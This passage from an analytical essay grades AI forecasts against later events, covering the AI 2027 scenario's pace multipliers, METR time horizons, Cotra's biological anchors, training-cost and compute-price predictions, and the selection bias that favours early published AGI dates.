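
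### Money and research speed

Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion, and the gap later widened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the largest AI company in the scenario had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The scenario's leading company reached only $55 billion by the end of the year.

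The speed of research was well behind the scenario in February. In the scenario, AI makes the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The group's estimate of the actual speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about what it had originally assumed for the scenario's first month, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025.

An invented example shows how such a revision affects the multiplier. Suppose the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.4, but the authors later decide that it really rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The speed-up grew by the predicted amount, but the multiplier is zero because the speed-up has only reached the original starting value of 1.2. A multiplier of zero reflects a real delay in reaching any fixed level, but it is a poor measure of the rate of growth.

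The evidence for the actual values was also thin. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The median member of Anthropic's technical staff later reported coding twice as fast with AI. The group thought this implied a much smaller speedup for AI research as a whole, because faster coding doesn't supply the computing power that experiments need.

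| Quantity | In the scenario | Actual | The scenario was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too high |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | too early |
| Leading company's revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly too low |
| Leading company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion | too low |
| Lead over the next company, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | too high |

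### Two curves for the time horizon

In February, METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was either slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario or well behind it, depending on which of two curves is used for the scenario's prediction. The first curve comes from AI 2027's April 2025 timelines model, which extended METR's trend. It is a central trajectory chosen from those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and progress was at 1.04 times its pace. The second curve is from the graph that was originally shared. That curve contained an error, and progress was at 0.66 times its pace.

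The erroneous curve belongs in the group's public forecasting record because it is the one readers saw, but the corrected curve is a better test of the model's assumptions. Neither helps much in judging whether events will keep following the scenario, because in the group's newer model, reaching the same ending requires a far steeper curve. At the end of 2026, the time horizon is about three working weeks (120 hours) on the old central trajectory and about a year on a trajectory the group built by hand in the newer model to match the scenario's speed.

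METR's May 2026 figure for the Mythos preview was just over 3 hours, so the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months to reach even 120 hours. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal capability index and put the strongest models at 30 to 40 hours, which would leave about two doublings.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using data from inside the companies, he finds that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI data for ambiguous tasks and tool errors. He concludes that the scenario's curve is more than 100 times too high. By his figures, the forecast is too high whichever curve is used, since three working weeks is 450 times as long as 16 minutes.

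The curve in AI 2027 was a forecast of METR's time-horizon measurements, and Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 warned of a possible gap between benchmark tasks and real work. His comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using time horizons to measure useful work than against the forecast itself. If AI 2027 underestimated the gap, its dates for automated research could be too early even if it forecast METR's figures perfectly.

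### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on the choice of metrics and averages. Kokotajlo used about 75 percent as his working figure. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

The rise from 65 percent doesn't measure acceleration alone, because the list of predictions had also changed. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. It also split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. If SWE-bench Verified had a multiplier of 0.19 in February, removing it alone would have raised the mean of the 15 individual predictions from 75 to 79 percent. Removing compute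 predictions that were near schedule would have lowered it.

Retiring old predictions from a forecasting record is a mistake, because later events don't change the fact that the SWE-bench forecast was wrong. Retiring them does make sense for someone who wants to know how the scenario compares with events now, since a later revenue figure contains most of the information in an earlier one.

The largest error in August was about public attention. AI 2027 predicted that more people would name AI as an important issue in a survey, but the survey showed no increase. The authors think AI has become much more prominent and wonder whether they chose the wrong measure. They also judged the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power. The scenario was more accurate about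 the technical gap, placing Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. The group later estimated the gap at about seven months.

### The November comparison

Three months later, events seemed to be ahead of the scenario on the research speed-up, which had been its weakest area. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

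Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put events 5 months ahead of the scenario. On this measure, the world had reached month 24 of the scenario by 10 November 2026, 19 months after the scenario's publication, so events had moved about 1.26 times as fast as the scenario predicted.

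If METR is right, the group's newer forecasts were also much too low. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the outcome percentile would be above 0.96.

METR's estimate may be wrong, however. It covers one company and relies on that company's own index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Zvi complains about the redactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own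 successors). The November comparison also covers only this speed-up, so it doesn't replace the August grading of all the metrics.

### What a multiplier below 1 implies

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) treats the February result as two-thirds of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and concludes that AGI will take longer than expected. But a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 made clear that 2027 was the authors' mode, not their median.

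If the scenario reaches AGI in mid-2027, 27 months after publication, and Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, 39 months after publication, then a world that matched his median would have a multiplier of 27/39, or 0.69. For Lifland's median of 2031, the multiplier would be 27/75, or 0.36. The table uses the curves reconstructed earlier to show where AGI would fall in each man's April 2025 distribution if a given multiplier held until AGI arrived.

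| Pace multiplier | AGI arrives | Kokotajlo's percentile | Lifland's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | July 2027 | 27th | 16th |
| 0.90 | October 2027 | 33rd | 18th |
| 0.75 | April 2028 | 45th | 23rd |
| 0.65 | September 2028 | 54th | 28th |
| 0.36 | mid-2031 | 86th | 50th |

The February multiplier of 0.65 puts AGI almost exactly at Kokotajlo's median and well before Lifland's. The August range of 0.70 to 0.90 puts it before both medians. If these multipliers are evidence of bias in either median, it is that Lifland's was too late.

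The grading didn't imply a delay relative to the authors' beliefs in February 2026 either. By then Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, later than the mid-2028 date the group had projected from the 65 percent pace. Within two months both men had moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project attributed this to METR's revised measurements and to newly tested models, which suggested that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

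The authors may have been much less uncertain about 2025 than about 2027, so the scenario's figures for 2025 may have been close to their medians. If their median for SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 85 percent, that forecast was too high, and therefore optimistic about capability, whatever their AGI medians were. Similarly, if the scenario's revenue figure was their median, that forecast was too low, and therefore pessimistic about growth.

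To show that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians were optimistic, a critic would need a multiplier that stayed well below 0.69 for Kokotajlo or 0.36 for Lifland, or would need their median dates to pass without AGI. Even that would be only one outcome for each forecaster. On the reconstructed curves, the absence of AGI in November 2026 is a censored result at the 12th percentile for Kokotajlo and the 9th for Lifland, so it is almost no evidence either way.

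The August 2026 forecasts for an automated coder will be easier to grade, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three percentiles from each author.

| Forecaster | P10 | P50 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

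The lognormal curve fitted earlier to two of Halstead's probabilities had a median of November 2028 and a P90 in 2043, so it was close at the median but seven years off at the P90. If an automated coder arrives in late 2027, that will be near Kokotajlo's median but earlier than the other two medians. All three revised their views in November, but a grader should keep the August figures as a separate forecast.

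### Grading by the authors and by others

The authors decide how to weight their predictions, which ones to retire and what value to enter for quantities nobody can observe directly. For example, they estimated that no company had conducted a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but said they were extremely uncertain. These choices could let them make their forecasts look more accurate than they were. The February grading shows little sign of this, since the authors led with 65 percent when they could have led with 84.

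Qualitative predictions leave even more room for interpretation. The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently" instead of finishing training once, and the authors counted this as correct. One commenter on the grading had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B or B−. The commenter also asked how the authors could grade the leading company's advantage without naming the company.

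Outside graders have reached a similar overall result. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written six months after the scenario's publication, found that a score on a test of computer use did not pass the level projected for August 2025 until 3 October. The level was projected for four to five months after publication and was reached after six, so the multiplier is between 0.67 and 0.83. Todd, who uses the authors' figure of 70 to 90 percent, calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. His conclusion and Naam's can both be right, because Todd looks mainly at benchmarks and revenue and Naam at work inside companies.

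*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a second case. It predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence from March 2026 and Google's Gemini look for faults in the results. The clearest miss in the review was AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected it to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but it was $60 billion at best.

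That verdict came about three months too soon. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. The prediction was almost exactly right if it referred to the leading companies combined, but still too high if it referred to a single company, since Anthropic had only about $65 billion in September.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Dubach, 2026) counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that events had confirmed by May 2026, including the importance of electricity supply, and eight about politics and the economy that had failed. Dubach argues that a vivid story with dates works well for things that follow steady trends, such as computing and investment, but badly for elections and political coalitions. The *AI 2027* gradings fit this pattern, since the worst errors in August concerned public opinion and the Chinese government.

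Dubach's count leaves out predictions whose dates have not yet passed. These include Aschenbrenner's date for AGI and his expectation, which Dubach also describes, that the US government will absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

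## Forecasts of compute, spending and cost

Because computing power has grown steadily, several forecasters have used it to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much training compute AGI will need, measured in the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and then work out when a company will be able to afford it. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations per second the human brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy gave a median of 2050.

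Moravec's first date was too early, and many forecasters now think Cotra's was much too late. Cotra described her inputs in enough detail for others to see where their own views differ from hers.

### How biological anchors produce a date

Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more precisely, a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. The "biological anchors" are comparisons with nature that suggest how much computation such a system might need, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation in all the brains that ever evolved. For each anchor, Cotra estimated the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, then combined the estimates into one weighted distribution. The method also allows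 some probability that no amount of compute would be enough, as Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

The other half of the calculation is the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. It depends on how much a company will spend on its largest training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. If the combined growth rate is constant, then

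years until affordable = log₁₀(required ÷ available) / log₁₀(growth factor per year)

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, effective compute has to grow by a factor of a trillion.

With Cotra's inputs, the probability that the necessary compute is affordable is about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability that transformative AI exists by those dates may differ. As Hadshar quotes her, Cotra thought the model would overstate that probability in the very short term, because datasets, testing or regulation could delay transformative AI, and understate it in the long term, because researchers might find an entirely different route. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she was unsure which effect was larger and used the output as a rough guide.

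The familiar date of 2050 is therefore a median, which Cotra adopted as her own view. Karnofsky argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is more useful for setting limits on the date than for finding it exactly. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040 and, according to Convergence Analysis, gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030.

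### Which input was wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) compares Cotra's growth rates with later measurements by Epoch AI. It relies on *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which reassesses Tom Davidson's 2023 model. That model extended Cotra's approach to include the effect of AI on AI research.

| Growth per year | Cotra's inputs, to 2025 | Epoch AI's estimates |
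|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 2.2-fold | about 2.6-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | about 1.3-fold | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's rate for spending follows from her forecasts of a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and a $1 billion run by 2025. Her rate for FLOP per dollar follows from her assumption that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Both rates were a little too low. Her rate for algorithmic efficiency was 30 percent a year, far below the actual rate of roughly 200 percent.

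The totals are less certain than they look. Alexander gives 3.6 both as the predicted growth in effective compute and as Epoch AI's estimate for physical compute alone. Crox's own totals are about 2.5 for Davidson's original model and 12 for the updated one. The rates in the table help to reconcile these figures. Multiplying Cotra's three rates gives about 3.7, and multiplying Epoch AI's gives between 10.5 and 12.5, depending on the rate for FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected spending to double only every 2 to 2.5 years after 2025, which lowers her total for that period to about 2.3, close to the 2.5 for Davidson's original model.

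An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The same formula gives the contribution of each correction.

| Inputs corrected | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Everything except algorithms | 4.6-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
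| All | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nearly all of the difference. The first row gives an earlier date than Cotra's median because it leaves out the slowdown she expected. With 3.6-fold growth until 2025 and 2.3-fold afterwards, the twelve orders of magnitude take until about 2050.

The last row probably exaggerates the correction, because growth may not continue at this pace for so long. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, the largest training run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2030. That would be about a year before effective compute has grown by twelve orders of magnitude. Crox thinks energy supply could begin to limit training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. He also expects spending to grow more slowly, because otherwise leading companies would soon each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on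 a new generation of data centres.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much less computation later models needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed about 44 times less. They fitted a trend in which the requirement halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year.

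Cotra then assumed slower progress than this, with halving times between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but that nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI, which might also require progress on several separate problems. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment from 68 to about 30 percent accounts for a little under a third of her error, and the difference between AlexNet and current models accounts for the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

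Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She also said there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to adjust the published rates.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed a less innocent explanation, that social pressure might have determined in advance which dates seemed respectable. If the estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep the date. As evidence, he noted that she later moved her dates in the same direction as prevailing opinion, and attributed this more to further thought and discussion than to events. He was not accusing her of deliberate deception.

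Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose another rate, since only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. He thought her date would still have been much too late even if she had raised the rate. The reader answered that her 2022 update shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She could therefore have made other defensible choices and reached an earlier date, but this doesn't show that social pressure stopped her.

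### How much of the correction is measurement

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's figures. But growth rates account for only about half of the change in the forecast. Crox also changed the amount of compute the model requires to fully automate the economy, and that amount is much harder to check.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
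|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, with growth slowing from 2025 (average of scenarios) | 2030 |

To set the new requirement, Crox estimated that AI systems from 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. He combined this with Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together, these lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox calls this the more debatable of his two changes and accepts that the 2.5 percent estimate is hard to support with evidence. He thinks the true share in 2024 was between 1 and 10 percent.

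Arguments about Cotra's model are mostly about the same input, required compute. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* said that replacing only her distribution of required compute with one he found reasonable would move the median to about 2030. Alexander, however, says that her most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as her full weighted average. Measurements of spending and efficiency can't settle this disagreement because they show how fast compute is growing, not how much is required.

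### Why the distribution was too narrow

Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used fixed rates for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. He thought the rates should be distributions that change over time.

The formula for the date shows what a fixed rate leaves out. The wait is the number of orders of magnitude needed, D, divided by the number gained each year, g. If the two are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale:

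variance of ln(wait) = variance of ln D + variance of ln g

A model with fixed growth rates omits the second term. Suppose D follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5.7, and effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year. These invented figures give a median wait of 30 years and an 8 percent chance of arrival within 10, roughly matching Cotra's results. Now suppose annual growth has a 50 percent chance of being 2.5-fold, a 25 percent chance of 1.6-fold and a 25 percent chance of tenfold. The median wait falls only to 28 years, but the chance of arrival within 10 years rises to 14 percent.

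Hobbhahn's criticism is therefore correct, but the narrow distribution was only part of the problem. If growth is tenfold, the chance of arrival within 10 years is 36 percent in this example. Allowing for uncertainty about growth accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between 8 and 36 percent. The rest comes from a central estimate of growth that was too low.

If Cotra had allowed for uncertain growth, she could also have seen which inputs deserved more research. She discussed which parameters mattered most and let readers try their own values. But her model had no range for algorithmic progress, an input based mainly on one paper, so it could not show how much of the uncertainty about the date came from that input.

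Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a lognormal distribution for one subjective input, how quickly trained judges can tell a model's writing from a person's. The distribution has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290, so σ is about 1.6. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of small compute requirements, because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Any forecast of this kind needs the same adjustment as training runs grow, because each larger run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out some of the lowest requirements.

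### A forecast that has not been tested

Transformative AI has not arrived, so events have not yet shown that Cotra's date was too late. The end of 2026 falls below the 8th percentile on her model's curve, so the absence of transformative AI by then is a censored result and no evidence against a median of 2050. When Alexander describes her conclusion as twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which events have not tested either.

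Her date could still turn out to be right if transformative AI needs far more compute than she assumed and faster algorithmic progress only makes up the difference. Another of Astral Codex Ten's readers objected that Alexander gave too little weight to the possibility that current methods will fail or that investment in AI will collapse, either of which could delay transformative AI by decades. Alexander thought a collapse in investment would delay it by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres cheaply and continue. A third reader replied that a collapse would also stop investment in new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year might stop growing.

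The growth rates have been tested, at least for the years since 2020, but some have been tested better than others. Outsiders can check figures for spending and chip prices. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on which task researchers measure, and Crox warns that efficiency may not act as a simple multiplier on compute. Cotra's figure of 30 percent was clearly too low, because even the AlexNet trend was more than twice as fast, but the size of the error is less certain.

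### The cost of the largest training run

Some forecasts of training costs could be checked sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' forecasts with Cotra's. The outcomes below are Epoch AI's estimates, since companies seldom publish training costs.

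| Forecast | Kind of number | Value | Later estimate | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), by 2025 | best guess | $1 billion | about $400 million (GPT-4.5) | probably too high |
| Superforecasters (2022), by end of 2024 | median | $35 million | at least $50 million (GPT-4, 2022) | too low |
| Superforecasters (2022), by end of 2030 | median | $100 million | already about $400 million | too low |
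| Superforecasters (2022), by end of 2030 | 95th percentile | $250 million | already about $400 million | too low |

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was already too low when they gave it, because GPT-4's training run in 2022 had cost more. OpenAI had not yet released the model or said anything about its cost. By early 2025, GPT-4.5 had exceeded even their 95th percentile for 2030. It had also exceeded their median for 2050, which was about $300 million, judging by the 8.4-year doubling time that Hadshar calculated from their answers.

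These forecasts were too low, and so pessimistic about growth. Some of the error came from the starting point. Participants argued, among other things, that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and many then applied a modest multiplier. They also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce spending, but companies used the savings to train larger models. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* argued in the participants' defense that they were forecasting before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investments in OpenAI. Another replied that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, about half of it as compute.

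Cotra based her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 on what companies could afford. In 2020 the largest technology companies each had roughly $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, so spending $1 billion on a promising experiment seemed feasible. If GPT-4.5, which cost $400 million in early 2025, was the most expensive run by the end of that year, her figure was too high by a factor of 2.5. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, however, that cost would reach $1 billion within 12 months, so her forecast may have been only slightly early. It also covered unreleased models, which she thought might cost 2 to 8 times as much to train as published ones, and outsiders may never learn whether such a run took place. In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, she said that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely.

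The wording of her nearer forecasts can obscure their percentiles. She thought it "quite likely" that a run costing at least $20 million would finish by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. A cost that is quite likely to be exceeded is below the median, so neither figure was her central estimate. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. If an unreleased model cost 2 to 8 times as much, the most expensive run cost between $9 million and $37 million. That range includes $20 million, so her first forecast may or may not have been correct.

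### The price of compute

Both groups underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and so overestimated its price. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already six times higher. Cotra's forecast for 2025, revised in 2022, was 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Extending Epoch AI's trend to that year gives about 6 × 10¹⁸, or 1.6 times as much.

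Hadshar points out that the tournament asked about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts of a half to two-thirds that large companies receive. Hadshar says this explains most of the difference between the two forecasts. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate was outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range.

When Alexander says that Cotra was close on price, he means its rate of change. The starting level in her 2020 report was much further off, and in 2022 she gave three corrections: a newer chip was 2 to 3 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and training used about 50 percent of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these raise the FLOP per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5, which equals 1.4 to 2 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. This error made her forecast date later.

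Small differences between growth rates matter more over longer periods. When Hadshar entered the superforecasters' medians for price, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, its median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from spending, which doubled every 8.4 years in the superforecasters' forecasts and every 2.5 in Cotra's, and from prices, which halved every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. The superforecasters' halving time for algorithmic progress, 1.6 years, was shorter than Cotra's, but it came from a question about image classification that covered only 2024 to 2030.

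The 2090 date comes from running the model with the superforecasters' inputs and is not their own forecast. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. When asked directly about transformative AI by that year, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75 percent chance. They presumably doubted other parts of the model, such as the idea that enough compute would lead to transformative AI.

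### Training compute and what companies disclose

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, according to the Epoch AI figures that Crox cites. At that rate, compute should slightly more than double in six months. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. The Metaculus hardware questions discussed earlier don't test forecasts of this growth trend.

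GPT-5 can show that a forecast of the compute used for a company's next main model was too high, but not a forecast of the largest training run so far, because a smaller run doesn't lower the record. Crox's updated version of Davidson's model predicted that a leading model of 2025 would use about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 probably used much less than that. Crox had already described the size of the predicted jump as partly an artefact of the model's automation curve and expected smoother progress.

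GPT-5 also shows why training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Developers had learned to improve models by training them further on reasoning problems and by letting them compute for longer before answering. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the size of training runs perfectly and still been wrong about what the models could do.

The most important missing data are the training compute figures for the leading models of 2026, which the companies have not disclosed. For an openly documented model, outsiders can use a standard approximation:

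training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Crox used this formula to estimate about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The sizes of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not public, so he inferred their parameter counts from the prices customers paid, and he called those estimates less well grounded. A threefold error in such an estimate equals about nine months of growth at 4.5-fold a year, enough to make an accurate forecast seem badly early or late. This uncertainty also limits how well anyone can grade the prediction in *AI 2027* for the largest training run.

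A disclosed figure is useful only if it comes with a definition of what it covers. The figure might include only the final training run, or also failed attempts, later training on reasoning problems and the computation used to generate training data. Cost figures are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4.5's estimated cost of $400 million is about 6 percent of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A forecast of $5 billion for "OpenAI's training costs" could be far too high or somewhat too low, depending on the definition.

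### Capital spending, construction dates and changes of plan

A technology company's capital spending covers more than training. It includes buildings, power equipment and chips that will serve customers for years, as well as equipment unrelated to AI. Crox at first wrote that the models of 2027 would come from data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. When a reader questioned this, he agreed that the data centres would very probably cost more. He added that if a single training run uses only about 5 percent of a company's compute budget, the forecast of training costs could still be roughly right while the total bill is much higher than the model's estimate.

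Companies publish expected capital spending as guidance, usually without a probability. Guidance is closer to a plan than to a forecast, because the company decides how much to order. Its date matters because companies can revise it during the year. Suppose a company expects in February to spend $50 billion that year, raises this to $60 billion in July and $68 billion in October, and spends $70 billion. In this invented example, actual spending is 1.4 times the February guidance but only 1.03 times the October guidance. By October the company has already spent most of the money, so a grader who uses only the latest figure will find almost no error in any year.

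Stock analysts forecast the same totals, but their estimates often follow the guidance. An analyst who publishes $61 billion in August has mostly repeated what the company said in July. A fair test of the analysts would use estimates published before the company gave any guidance. It would also have to allow for shared causes of spending across companies. If four companies all exceed their guidance during the same boom, and the correlation between their results is 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent observations under the formula for grouped questions.

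Data-centre dates need a definition of completion, because a site may open in phases. Suppose an operator announces one gigawatt of capacity within 24 months, has half of it running on time and completes the rest after 30 months. The full site took 1.25 times as long as planned, but a report could truthfully say that the data centre "opened on schedule". A list of only finished sites would make operators look more punctual than they are, for the same reason that resolved questions favour early arrivals. Forecasters lack a full list of announced sites with their original dates and capacities, including sites that operators later delayed, reduced or cancelled. They could use such a list to calculate uplifts like those that planners use for railways.

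Long-term spending plans are even easier to mistake for forecasts with known outcomes. Reports have put OpenAI's planned spending on compute through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion and then $856 billion. The last figure is 43 percent higher than the first, either because the company decided to buy more compute or because it expects to pay more for the same amount, or both. Only higher expected prices would suggest that it had underestimated costs. None of the three plans can be compared with actual spending until the end of 2030, and a grader will then need to know how much compute each plan was meant to buy in order to distinguish extra purchases from underestimated costs.

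## Public predictions and which ones get recorded

Many AI forecasts reach the public as remarks in interviews, books and posts. These are not a random sample of what people believe, because someone has to decide to make a prediction and someone else has to find it worth repeating. If predictions of early dates are more likely to pass both steps, the recorded predictions will be more optimistic about the pace of AI progress than the views of everyone who could have made one.

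### How selection favours early dates

*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes several ways published predictions can be unrepresentative. First, people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. A researcher who expects human-level AI in five years is therefore more likely to say so than one who expects it about when everyone else does. This favours very late dates as well as very early ones, so by itself it could widen the range of published dates without moving the middle. But early dates are also more alarming. People who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to discuss its consequences than people who expect it in a century, and publishers have more reason to print the early predictions.

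Collectors of predictions can add their own bias. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. One collection counted Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also included several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors recorded only the first answer, so the wording of the question determined the figure of 70 years.

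Even careful collectors can't always avoid a bias toward early dates. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five may have no reason to. The median published date would then be in the 2020s, while the median of all ten beliefs would be around 2050.

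Surveys should reduce these effects, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering is quick and anonymous. But surveys don't remove selection in who enters the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic researchers are more likely to work on AGI.

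### Public statements compared with surveys

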